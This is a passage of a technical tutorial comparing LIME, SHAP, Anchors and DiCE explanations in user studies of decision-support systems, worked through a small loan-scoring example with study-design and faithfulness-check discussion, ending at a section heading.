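# Comparing explanation representations in user studies of decision-support systems that use model-agnostic explainers

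## What these studies compare, and what "explanation quality" can mean

A decision-support system is software that gives a person, such as a loan officer or doctor, a prediction or recommendation while the person makes the decision. Many of these systems use models that are too complex to read directly, so researchers have written explainers, methods that produce an explanation of a model's output. Four well-known explainers, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, produce numbers, conditions or altered inputs, which someone has to turn into a chart, a table or a sentence before a loan officer can use them. User studies test how people read the result.

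*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses the example of a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. Suppose the bank's model gives her a score of 0.41, the average applicant scores 0.60, and the model recommends a loan for scores of 0.50 or higher. The loan officer might see a bar chart with one bar per feature, showing that her account balance lowers the score by 0.15, her income lowers it by 0.05, and her age raises it by 0.01. Or the officer might see a sentence to pass on to her: "If you had $14,000 in your account, the model would have recommended the loan."

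Both explanations are local, meaning that each explains only one prediction. They are also post-hoc, because they are produced after the model is trained, and model-agnostic, because the explainer needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for the model-agnostic approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. With this approach, a bank can replace its model without teaching its staff a new kind of explanation, and it can explain one model in several ways to suit different people.

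The bar chart shows an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME and SHAP produce attributions. The sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. DiCE produces these. The form goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gives the example "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Anchors produces rule explanations, which are conditions under which the model almost always gives the same prediction. For this applicant, a rule might be "if balance is under $5,000 and income is under $55,000, then no loan".

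The chart and the sentence differ in both content (contributions versus a target balance) and representation (picture versus text). The attribution could also be written as a sentence ("your balance lowered your score by 0.15"), and the counterfactual could be shown in a table with a column for today's values and a column for the required ones. So if loan officers prefer the "if you had" sentence, that preference alone wouldn't show whether they prefer sentences to charts or targets to contributions.

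### From the model to the measured response

In every study of this kind, a model makes a prediction, an explainer generates content to explain it, a designer chooses how to represent that content, a reader looks at the result, and the researcher measures some response. A difference in response between two groups can come from any of these steps.

| Link | In the loan case | How a difference can arise here |
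|---|---|---|
| Model | The scoring model and its 0.41 | One group gets more cases on which the model is wrong |
| Explainer | The method behind the chart or the sentence | Two explainers pick out different features for the same applicant |
| Content | Contributions, or a target balance | One explanation contains something to act on and the other does not |
| Representation | Bars, table or sentence | Bars make sizes easy to compare; a long sentence takes more time |
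| Reader | Loan officer or applicant | One group happens to include more people who know lending |
| Measured response | A rating, a prediction or a decision | Fluent text may raise ratings and leave predictions no better |

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, object to testing the chain only as a whole, because an end-to-end result does not show which part succeeded or failed. They recommend testing components individually, then in groups, then as a complete system, as software engineers do. They use familiar examples to argue that representation should be treated as a separate component. Arabic and Roman numerals can express the same quantities, but arithmetic is far easier with Arabic numerals. A digital clock is better for reading the exact time, and an analogue clock is better for keeping track of an interval.

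*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a small medical pilot in which ten clinicians reviewed three patient cases with several explanations and rated each type. SHAP plots of the features that matter across all patients averaged 4.5, counterfactual statements 4.2, and LIME explanations of single predictions 3.1. These scores don't isolate the effect of the explainer, because the SHAP plots and LIME explanations also answered different questions, and the counterfactuals were presented as sentences. The clinicians' dislike of the LIME output may be real, but the study design cannot show that LIME caused it.

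*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes operators, such as bankers, who know the field and use the model's output to decide, from subjects, such as customers, who know less about it and want to understand or contest a decision about themselves. The loan applicant is a subject, and she may read more into the counterfactual than it contains. In *We Need Explanation Cards*, she reasons that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and will have the missing $10,000 by the age of 34. But her income and age will both have changed by then, so a complex model may no longer approve her at $14,000, even though the explanation was correct for her original application.

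As part of their proposal, Sokol and Vogt suggest that a new explainer of an established type, such as counterfactuals, needs only computed checks, because earlier studies have already tested the type on people. But they also warn that user-study results often fail to carry over from one setting to another. The applicant's savings plan is a reason to give that warning more weight than the suggestion.

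### Correct, comprehensible, useful

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is true to the model, that a reader can understand it, or that it helps someone decide. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties that concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. The three meanings above are usually enough to follow a user study.

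Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. It does not depend on whether the model is right about the world. If the bank's model has learned from bad data that higher incomes mean more defaults, a correct chart will show the applicant's income counting against her. A loan officer who sees such a chart cannot tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) treat this problem as a reason to keep human judgements of plausibility separate from tests of faithfulness.

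Researchers can estimate an explanation's correctness computationally, without study participants. One method changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Another uses artificial data in which the researcher has chosen which features determine the outcome, and checks whether the explanation identifies them. Each method relies on its own assumptions, and the two can give conflicting estimates for the same explanation.

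Comprehensibility depends on the reader. A program can count the features in a chart or the words in a sentence, and shorter explanations may well be easier to understand, but only people can show whether they understood. Measuring usefulness for a decision also requires people, along with a task that has better and worse answers, such as predicting which loan applicants will repay. An explanation can be clear and correct without changing a loan officer's decisions.

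An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another. Ribeiro and colleagues used bar charts of word weights to explain two classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. For the sentence "This is not bad", the chart for one of them, a neural network, showed positive weights for both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together made the sentence positive. Those weights are justified, but a reader who sees a positive weight for "bad" may conclude that something is broken.

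In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how an explanation's correctness affects understanding. They simulated a classifier and its data, line plots of values over time, so they knew exactly which stretch of each plot determined the classifier's decision. Two hundred participants saw plots with a highlighted region that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and had to predict the decision. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. The highlighting imitated an attribution and did not come from LIME or SHAP, so the exact levels may not transfer. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a slightly higher correctness score improves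 understanding.

Readers can also favour an explanation for reasons unrelated to its correctness. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared written narratives with highlighted text in a system for spotting fake reviews. Participants described the narratives as structured, coherent and human-like, and the highlighting as opaque and seemingly arbitrary, although only the highlighting had formally demonstrated accuracy. Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one merely a wasted effort. That ranking seems right for a bank, because a loan officer will at least notice that a chart is confusing.

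### Who takes part and what they do

The usual terms for such tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts experts to work on the real task, or on a part of it. Loan officers would decide actual applications with the explanations in front of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much would an explanation written by a person have helped?
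- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so samples are larger and cheaper.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A computed quantity, such as the number of features in the explanation, stands in for quality. The two authors consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the general kind of model or explanation.

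The level of evaluation limits what researchers can conclude. A test with lay volunteers can show that one chart is easier to read than another, but not that it improves lending, because the volunteers don't make loans in the study.

Forward simulation is the best-known human-grounded task. Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In Baer and colleagues' version, people practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The score measures how well they can predict the model's output, which is a different skill from judging who will repay a loan.

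Self-reported ratings record people's agreement with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". They are quick to collect but measure how well people feel they understand the algorithm, which often differs from how well they do on a test.

Reliance is the extent to which people follow the system's advice, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites one common definition, under which people rely appropriately when they agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. Researchers often record a person's first decision, the system's advice and the final decision, but they label the outcomes differently. Someone who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it shows "appropriate reliance" under one scheme in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

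A single reliance score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was correct, people followed it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If most of the advice is correct, an equal increase in following correct and incorrect advice will still raise the overall score.

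Researchers must also decide how many conditions each participant sees. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, such as only charts or only sentences, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, as the ten clinicians did, and the researcher compares each person's responses across conditions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% used within-subjects designs, and about 15% mixed the two.

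The within-subjects design needs fewer people, which matters when the participants are specialists; one study in the review had five radiologists. Its weakness is carry-over. A loan officer who has just read that the applicant needs $14,000 will have that figure in mind when looking at the bar chart of the same case. A between-subjects design avoids carry-over, but because its groups contain different people, it needs random assignment and enough participants for individual differences to even out. Some studies in the review recruited more than a thousand.

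### Why researchers keep asking for such studies

Most new explainers are published without being tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had run one. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would miss a user study that the abstract did not mention in the expected words.

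Narrower counts give higher shares of papers with user studies. Nauta and colleagues read 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and one in five included an evaluation with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as presenting new methods and 11% as including user studies. A share between a tenth and a fifth is more believable for machine-learning conferences. User studies are more common in human-computer interaction, which neither count covered.

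Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% named not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation as a challenge. Running a user study does not automatically solve this problem. In many of the human evaluations that Suh and colleagues examined, participants only answered yes or no to whether they found the method explainable, or said whether they preferred the new explanation or an obviously worse one.

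## Generating the explanations: LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE on one case

An explainer's output depends on settings that the finished chart usually doesn't show. In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) designed representations for LIME, Anchors, SHAP and DiCE and tested all four with end-users. The four explainers compute quite different things, which is easiest to see on a model small enough to work by hand.

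Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two yes-or-no features, steady income (I) and good credit history (H), each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.3IH

The last term is an interaction that adds 0.3 only for people who have both. The bank approves a loan at a score of 0.45 or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| Steady income | Good credit history | Score | Decision |
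|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Approve |

The applicant whose score we want to explain has both a steady income and a good credit history, so she gets 0.9. How much her income contributes depends on her credit history. Steady income adds 0.3 for someone without a good credit history (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.6 for someone with one (0.9 − 0.3). An attribution gives income only one number, and LIME and SHAP calculate that number in different ways.

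### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost like a straight line close to one case. LIME fits that line in four steps.

1. It describes the case by components that a person can understand, each either present or absent. For a text these are words; for the applicant they are "steady income" and "good credit history".
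2. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching components off at random, and runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using at most K components. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the fit makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

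Here f(z) is the real model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score, and π(z) is the weight. The weight shrinks exponentially with the squared distance from the original case, at a rate set by the kernel width. With a small width, only the nearest copies matter.

The loan model has so few cases that all four can go into the fit, without random sampling. Let each changed feature halve the weight. The applicant herself then has weight 1, the two cases that differ from her in one feature have 0.5 each, and the case that differs in both has 0.25. The cases with a good credit history together weigh twice as much as those without (1.5 against 0.75), so the 0.6 that income is worth to people with a good history counts twice:

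- income: (2 × 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5
- credit history: (2 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3

The weighted average score is 0.6, and each feature has a weighted average of 2/3, so the constant is 0.6 − (0.5 + 0.3) × 2/3 = 0.067. LIME's simple model is therefore 0.067 + 0.5I + 0.3H, which predicts 0.867 for the applicant, whose actual score is 0.9. The two differ because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction, and LIME's fit spreads the resulting error over all four cases.

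The kernel width considerably affects the coefficients, even for the same model and applicant. The coefficients would be 0.45 and 0.25 if all four cases had equal weight, and would approach 0.6 and 0.4 if changed copies had almost no weight.

LIME must first turn an applicant's numerical features, such as balance and age, into components that are either present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins holding equal shares of the training data, so a component might be "balance between $2,000 and $6,000". To make a copy, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value from inside it. A component counts as present if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

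The two authors proved that, given enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the applicant falls into. Two people with balances of $2,100 and $5,900 who share all their other bins would get the same explanation, even if the model scored them differently. A few dollars more could push one of them over a boundary and change the explanation completely. The authors also showed that a coefficient can cancel out to zero at some kernel widths. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that binning first also spreads the copies over the whole range of the data, so only the weights keep the explanation local.

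### SHAP: a fair division of the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The payoff for a set of features S, written v(S), is the score to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. With M features, feature i receives

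φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to a set. The first bracket makes the result an average over all the orders in which the features could be added. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half.

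To compute v(S), a researcher has to decide what to substitute for the unknown features. One option is to use the values from a single reference case, such as an applicant with neither steady income nor a good history. Another is to average over a set of cases, here the four possible applicants. With averaging, the value when only income is known is the mean score of the two applicants with steady income, (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7.

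| | All-zero reference | Average of the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Only income known | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only credit history known | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income's share | (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = **0.45** | (0.225 + 0.3) / 2 = **0.2625** |
| Credit history's share | (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = **0.25** | (0.125 + 0.2) / 2 = **0.1625** |

The shares in each column add up to the difference between the starting score and 0.9, which is 0.7 in one column and 0.425 in the other. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's fit lacks it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that SHAP values against a set of references are the average of the values against each reference separately, which provides a check on the second column. For income, the four references give 0.45, 0.6, 0 and 0, which average 0.2625. The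 zeros come from the two references who also have steady income, because a feature that matches its reference value gets no credit.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, only one way of dividing the score has local accuracy and two other reasonable properties. Someone still has to choose v, so a prediction can have more than one set of SHAP values, although users sometimes take the proof to mean that only one set is correct. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compared several versions in use and concluded that their results differ so much that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. The two columns above support this conclusion, since income's share falls by more than 40% when the reference changes.

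When features are correlated, SHAP values also depend on how unknown features are filled in. Suppose that 40% of the bank's applicants have both steady income and a good history, 40% have neither, 10% have only steady income, and 10% have only a good history. The average score is then 0.52. The marginal approach fills in an unknown feature from the whole pool of applicants and gives income 0.24 and history 0.14. The conditional approach fills it in only from applicants who share the known feature. Since most people with steady income also have a good history, knowing one helps predict the other, and the values move closer together, to 0.21 and 0.17. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a feature that the model does not use gets as much conditional credit as a correlated feature that it does use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the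 conditional approach, but their practical method usually assumes independent features, which leads to the marginal one.

That practical method, Kernel SHAP, is close to LIME. The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, so Kernel SHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it doesn't sort numerical features into bins or limit how many features enter the fit, and it uses different weights. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that are infinite for the case with no features known and the case with all of them known, which forces the fit to pass exactly through both scores. With the all-zero reference, the constant must be 0.2 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.7. The values that then come closest to the two remaining cases are 0.45 and 0.25. (LIME with equal weights gave the same pair, but with more features the two can differ.)

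### Anchors: a condition that is enough

Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) presented a different kind of explainer in *Anchors*. They were worried that people apply a linear explanation to cases it doesn't fit. A LIME chart doesn't show how far from the original case its explanation still holds. An anchor applies only where its conditions hold, so its limits are explicit.

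Two quantities define a good anchor. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule for which the model makes the same decision as for the case being explained. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. A rule A counts as an anchor if it is true of the original case and

precision(A) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets, 0.95 in the original paper. Among the rules that pass, the algorithm prefers the one with the highest coverage. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the candidates for the loan applicant are these:

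| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good credit history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steady income and good credit history | 1 | 0.25 |

The anchor is "steady income". Adding the credit history keeps the precision at 1 but halves the coverage, so the longer rule loses.

A real model has too many possible cases to list, so Anchors estimates a rule's precision by sampling. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it holds the rule's conditions fixed, draws the rest of the row from a dataset, and counts how often the model's decision stays the same. It takes most of its samples from candidates that are hard to tell apart and keeps the ten best at each step. It accepts a rule only when the samples show, at a confidence level the researcher sets, that the rule's true precision exceeds the threshold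 τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran Anchors on data from Lending Club, an online lender. One anchor was a credit score of 649 or lower, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Another anchor, for a good loan, required a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. They also simulated two readers of the explanations. A reader who applied each LIME explanation to every new loan predicted the model's decision correctly 77% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who applied each anchor only where its conditions held was right at least 96% of the time, but could make a prediction for only 17% to 29% of loans. Because the simulated readers followed fixed habits, these figures describe the explanations more than they describe how people would use them.

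Anchors work poorly near the decision boundary. For one man in an income dataset, the model predicted a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, age band and occupation. Almost any change would have altered the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

### DiCE: changes that would flip the decision

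The name DiCE stands for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, started from a practical complaint about single counterfactuals. If a refused applicant learns only that a lower rent would have got her the loan, and she can't move, the explanation is no help to her. DiCE therefore searches for several counterfactuals at once. For k of them, it minimises

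(average prediction loss) + λ₁ × (average distance from the original) − λ₂ × (diversity)

The prediction loss penalizes counterfactuals that fail to reach the other decision. The distance term favours small changes. For a yes-or-no feature, the distance is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all features of that kind. For numerical features, DiCE divides each change by how much the feature typically varies in the data. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, where the similarity between two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). The determinant is zero if any two counterfactuals are identical. The DiCE paper uses λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, chosen after trying a range of weights.

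For the approved applicant, a counterfactual is a change that would lead to a refusal. Losing only her good credit history leaves her score at 0.5, which is still an approval. Losing only her steady income lowers it to 0.3, and losing both lowers it to 0.2. Either score means refusal, so the closest counterfactual is the loss of steady income alone.

Requesting two counterfactuals shows the trade-off between distance and diversity. Both refusals are valid, so the prediction loss can be ignored. Losing income changes one of the two features, a distance of 0.5, and losing both is a distance of 1. Returning "loses income" twice gives a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, with no diversity to subtract. Returning one of each raises the distance term to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, but their similarity is 1 / 1.5 = 0.667, so their diversity is 1 − 0.667² = 0.556. The total is 0.375 − 0.556 = −0.18, so the mixed pair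 has the lower loss. With λ₂ below 0.225, the duplicate pair would have the lower loss. The mixed pair is hardly more useful to a reader, though, because losing income is enough by itself to cause a refusal.

Users need to tell DiCE which changes make sense. Without such constraints, it has produced one counterfactual in which a bail applicant would have gone free if he had been Caucasian, and others in which people earned more after getting married. Such results can expose bias in a model, but nobody can act on them. Users can fix some features or set a range, such as "income cannot increase beyond 200,000". In the loan example, if only credit history may change, there is no counterfactual.

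### One score, five outputs

| Explainer | Output for the applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Income 0.5, history 0.3 | In a simple model that roughly fits cases like hers, how much does each feature add? |
| SHAP, all-zero reference | Income 0.45, history 0.25 | How do her features divide the gap between her score and that of someone with neither? |
| SHAP, average reference | Income 0.2625, history 0.1625 | How do they divide the gap between her score and the average score? |
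| Anchors | Steady income → approve | What is enough to keep the approval? |
| DiCE | No steady income → refuse | What change would reverse the decision? |

The four outputs are all correct answers to different questions. LIME and SHAP assign credit history a sizeable value, but the anchor and the counterfactual omit it because the bank would approve the applicant without it. The anchor and the counterfactual contain the same feature in this small model, but in other models they often differ. For example, if either of two features were enough for approval, an applicant with both would have a one-feature anchor, but her counterfactual would have to change both features.

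Readers may also wrongly subtract an attribution from the model's score to predict the score without that feature. A loan officer who sees +0.45 for steady income might subtract it from an applicant's score of 0.9 and conclude that the bank would still just approve her at 0.45 without it. The model would actually give her 0.3, a drop of 0.6, because she has a good credit history and the 0.45 is an average of the effect of steady income with and without one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, found this kind of reading in published applied papers, and note that no standard attribution method supports it without strong extra assumptions.

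This affects what a study can fairly test. The question "Would the model approve her without steady income?" almost restates the counterfactual, so participants who see counterfactuals should do well on it in nearly any format. Those who see SHAP values could get it wrong by doing careful arithmetic with them.

### Settings to fix and report

Each of these numbers depends on a choice that another researcher could reasonably have made differently. The table lists the choices researchers need to make before they show participants anything.

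| Setting | Explainers | Effect in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained, and the cutoff for a decision | All | With a cutoff of 0.55, LIME and SHAP give the same numbers, but the anchor needs both features and losing either one reverses the decision |
| Reference data | SHAP | Income gets 0.45 or 0.2625 |
| Sampling: source of the cases, number, random seed | All | If 80% of applicants had steady income, the anchor's coverage would be 0.8 |
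| Kernel width | LIME | Income gets anything from 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Number of features | LIME, SHAP | Limited to one feature, LIME's model predicts 0.767 for the applicant |
| Precision threshold | Anchors | At 0.5, the empty rule would pass |
| Features that may change, number of counterfactuals, weights | DiCE | If income must stay fixed, there is no counterfactual |

LIME limits the number of features when it fits its model. With SHAP, researchers normally compute every value and then display only the largest, so the visible bars no longer add up to the score unless the chart includes one for "all other features".

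The report should also include the random seeds. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors all draw random samples, and the original DiCE starts its search from random points, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same case. Researchers should check how much the runs differ before the study begins. DiCE allows different weights for each person, but Mothilal and colleagues used the same ones throughout because it seemed problematic to them to give people counterfactuals produced under different settings. The same reasoning applies to the cases in a user study.

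Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the reference data, how the method treats an absent feature, the sampling design, the number of samples and seeds, the method's mathematical guarantees, the results of checks, and known weaknesses. Their worked example for a credit-risk model takes one paragraph, in which they specify 14 features and 1,000 reference cases and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. The checklist is only for attributions, so a study that also uses rules or counterfactuals has to add the precision threshold for rules and the permitted changes for counterfactuals.

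In the hospital study *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) gave 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. The attributions used the median of 100 random training cases as their reference, and the rules and counterfactuals used the 95th percentile of risk as their cutoff. The attributions showed the five features with the largest values, plus any others that appeared in the rule or counterfactual for the same patient. They therefore showed 5.6 features on average, while the rules had 3.8 conditions and the counterfactuals changed 3.8 features. The detailed methods section lets readers see that the attributions, which had the strongest effects on the clinicians, also gave them more features to look at.

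### Which explainers are model-agnostic

An explainer is model-agnostic if it works with any kind of model and needs only the model's outputs. A researcher could run it on the bank's model by submitting any applicants they chose and reading the scores, without knowing anything else about the model. Seldon's *Introduction* to Alibi, its library of explainers, similarly distinguishes black-box methods, which need only outputs for given inputs, from white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals.

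LIME and Anchors are model-agnostic, but SHAP and DiCE are model-agnostic only in some versions. Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic. Tree SHAP, which works only on models built from decision trees, and Deep SHAP, which works on neural networks, are not, but researchers often choose them because they are faster. The original version of DiCE is not model-agnostic either. Mothilal and colleagues assumed a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope at each point, and followed those slopes to find counterfactuals. According to InterpretML's *Releases* page for the DiCE software, a later version added three model-agnostic search methods: random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a search through the training data for suitable cases. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* still includes the slope-based methods alongside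 them. If a paper says only "we used SHAP and DiCE", readers can't tell whether its explanations were model-agnostic.

Integrated Gradients is the method most likely to get the label by mistake. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Like SHAP, it compares a case x with a reference case x′. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the case and adds up the model's gradient, its slope with respect to each feature, along the way:

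IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the loan model with the all-zero reference, both features equal α at each point on the line. The slope for income there is 0.3 + 0.3α, which averages 0.45 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for credit history is 0.1 + 0.3α, which averages 0.25. These are exactly the SHAP values. (The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of 0 and 0 and a case of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, and the Shapley method splits it equally.)

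Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a decision tree that gives the same four scores to the same four kinds of applicant. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the model-agnostic versions of DiCE produce the same explanations as before, because they use only those scores. Integrated Gradients gives 0 for both features, because a tree's output is flat with sudden jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it has one. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that the attributions add up correctly requires the model to be continuous, and a tree is not. Estimating the slopes from small changes to the inputs would remove the need to see inside the model, but the result for a tree would be just as useless.

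Brown and colleagues describe all three of their explanation types as model-agnostic, which they define as applicable to models of any type, but they produced the attributions with Integrated Gradients on a neural network. Perhaps they meant attributions in general, since other methods can produce them for any model. The label doesn't affect what the 39 clinicians saw or how they responded, but it matters to a hospital that wants to act on the result. The paper lists gradient-boosted trees and random forests among the models in clinical use, and a hospital using either would have to get its attributions from another explainer, such as SHAP, whose output the clinicians in this study never saw.

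## Checking the explanations against the model before people see them

Participants in a user study can't see how the model works, so they can't tell whether an odd-looking chart is the fault of the model or the explainer. A reasonable-looking chart can also mislead them. It may show a low account balance counting against an applicant when the model actually relied on something absurd that the explainer missed, such as the weekday she applied. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that people may then come to trust a flawed model.

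High ratings don't show that an explanation is correct, because even a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no useful information, can satisfy people. Plausibility and correctness can also diverge in computational experiments. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square that hinted at the answer. Some training methods shifted the models' heatmaps towards the object in the picture, where a person would expect them, and raised the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on pictures without the hint rose by at most 1.6 points, and the more plausible heatmaps were not reliably more faithful to the model.

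Researchers need to check explanations against the model before showing them to anyone. They can easily check a counterfactual by entering the applicant's changed details into the model and seeing whether the decision changes. For a rule, they can draw new cases that satisfy it and count how often the model makes the same decision. Attributions are harder to check because the model does not output the contribution of income, or of any other feature, for comparison.

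### How well the explanation fits the model nearby

Researchers can measure how closely LIME's simple model follows the real one. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the real model's scores that the simple model reproduces, with the same weights as in the fit. In the two-feature loan model from the previous section, LIME's simple model misses the four scores by 0.03, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.13. With the weights, the squared errors add up to 0.01 and the total squared variation to 0.18:

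R² = 1 − 0.01 / 0.18 = 0.94

Fits to realistic models are often much worse. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. The explanations had a median R² of 0.545, and a fifth had an R² below 0.5.

R² measures the fit only in the neighbourhood the researcher chose, so a high value is weaker evidence than it looks. If all four loan cases have equal weight, R² is 0.92 and the coefficient for income is 0.45. R² rises to 0.98 and the coefficient to 0.57 if a case's weight is cut to a tenth for each changed feature, but the better fit doesn't make 0.57 the true contribution of income.

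R² can also barely change when the explanation does. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands and passed it to the same forest. LIME's attribution for age changed about three times as much as it did between two ordinary runs, but the median R² fell only from 0.545 to 0.544.

For SHAP, the corresponding check is local accuracy, which tests whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. SHAP constructs the attributions to meet this condition, so the check can catch a programming mistake but not a misleading division of credit. In the loan example with the all-zero reference, attributions of 0 for income and 0.7 for credit history would also pass, although the actual SHAP values are 0.45 and 0.25.

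### Altering the features ranked highest

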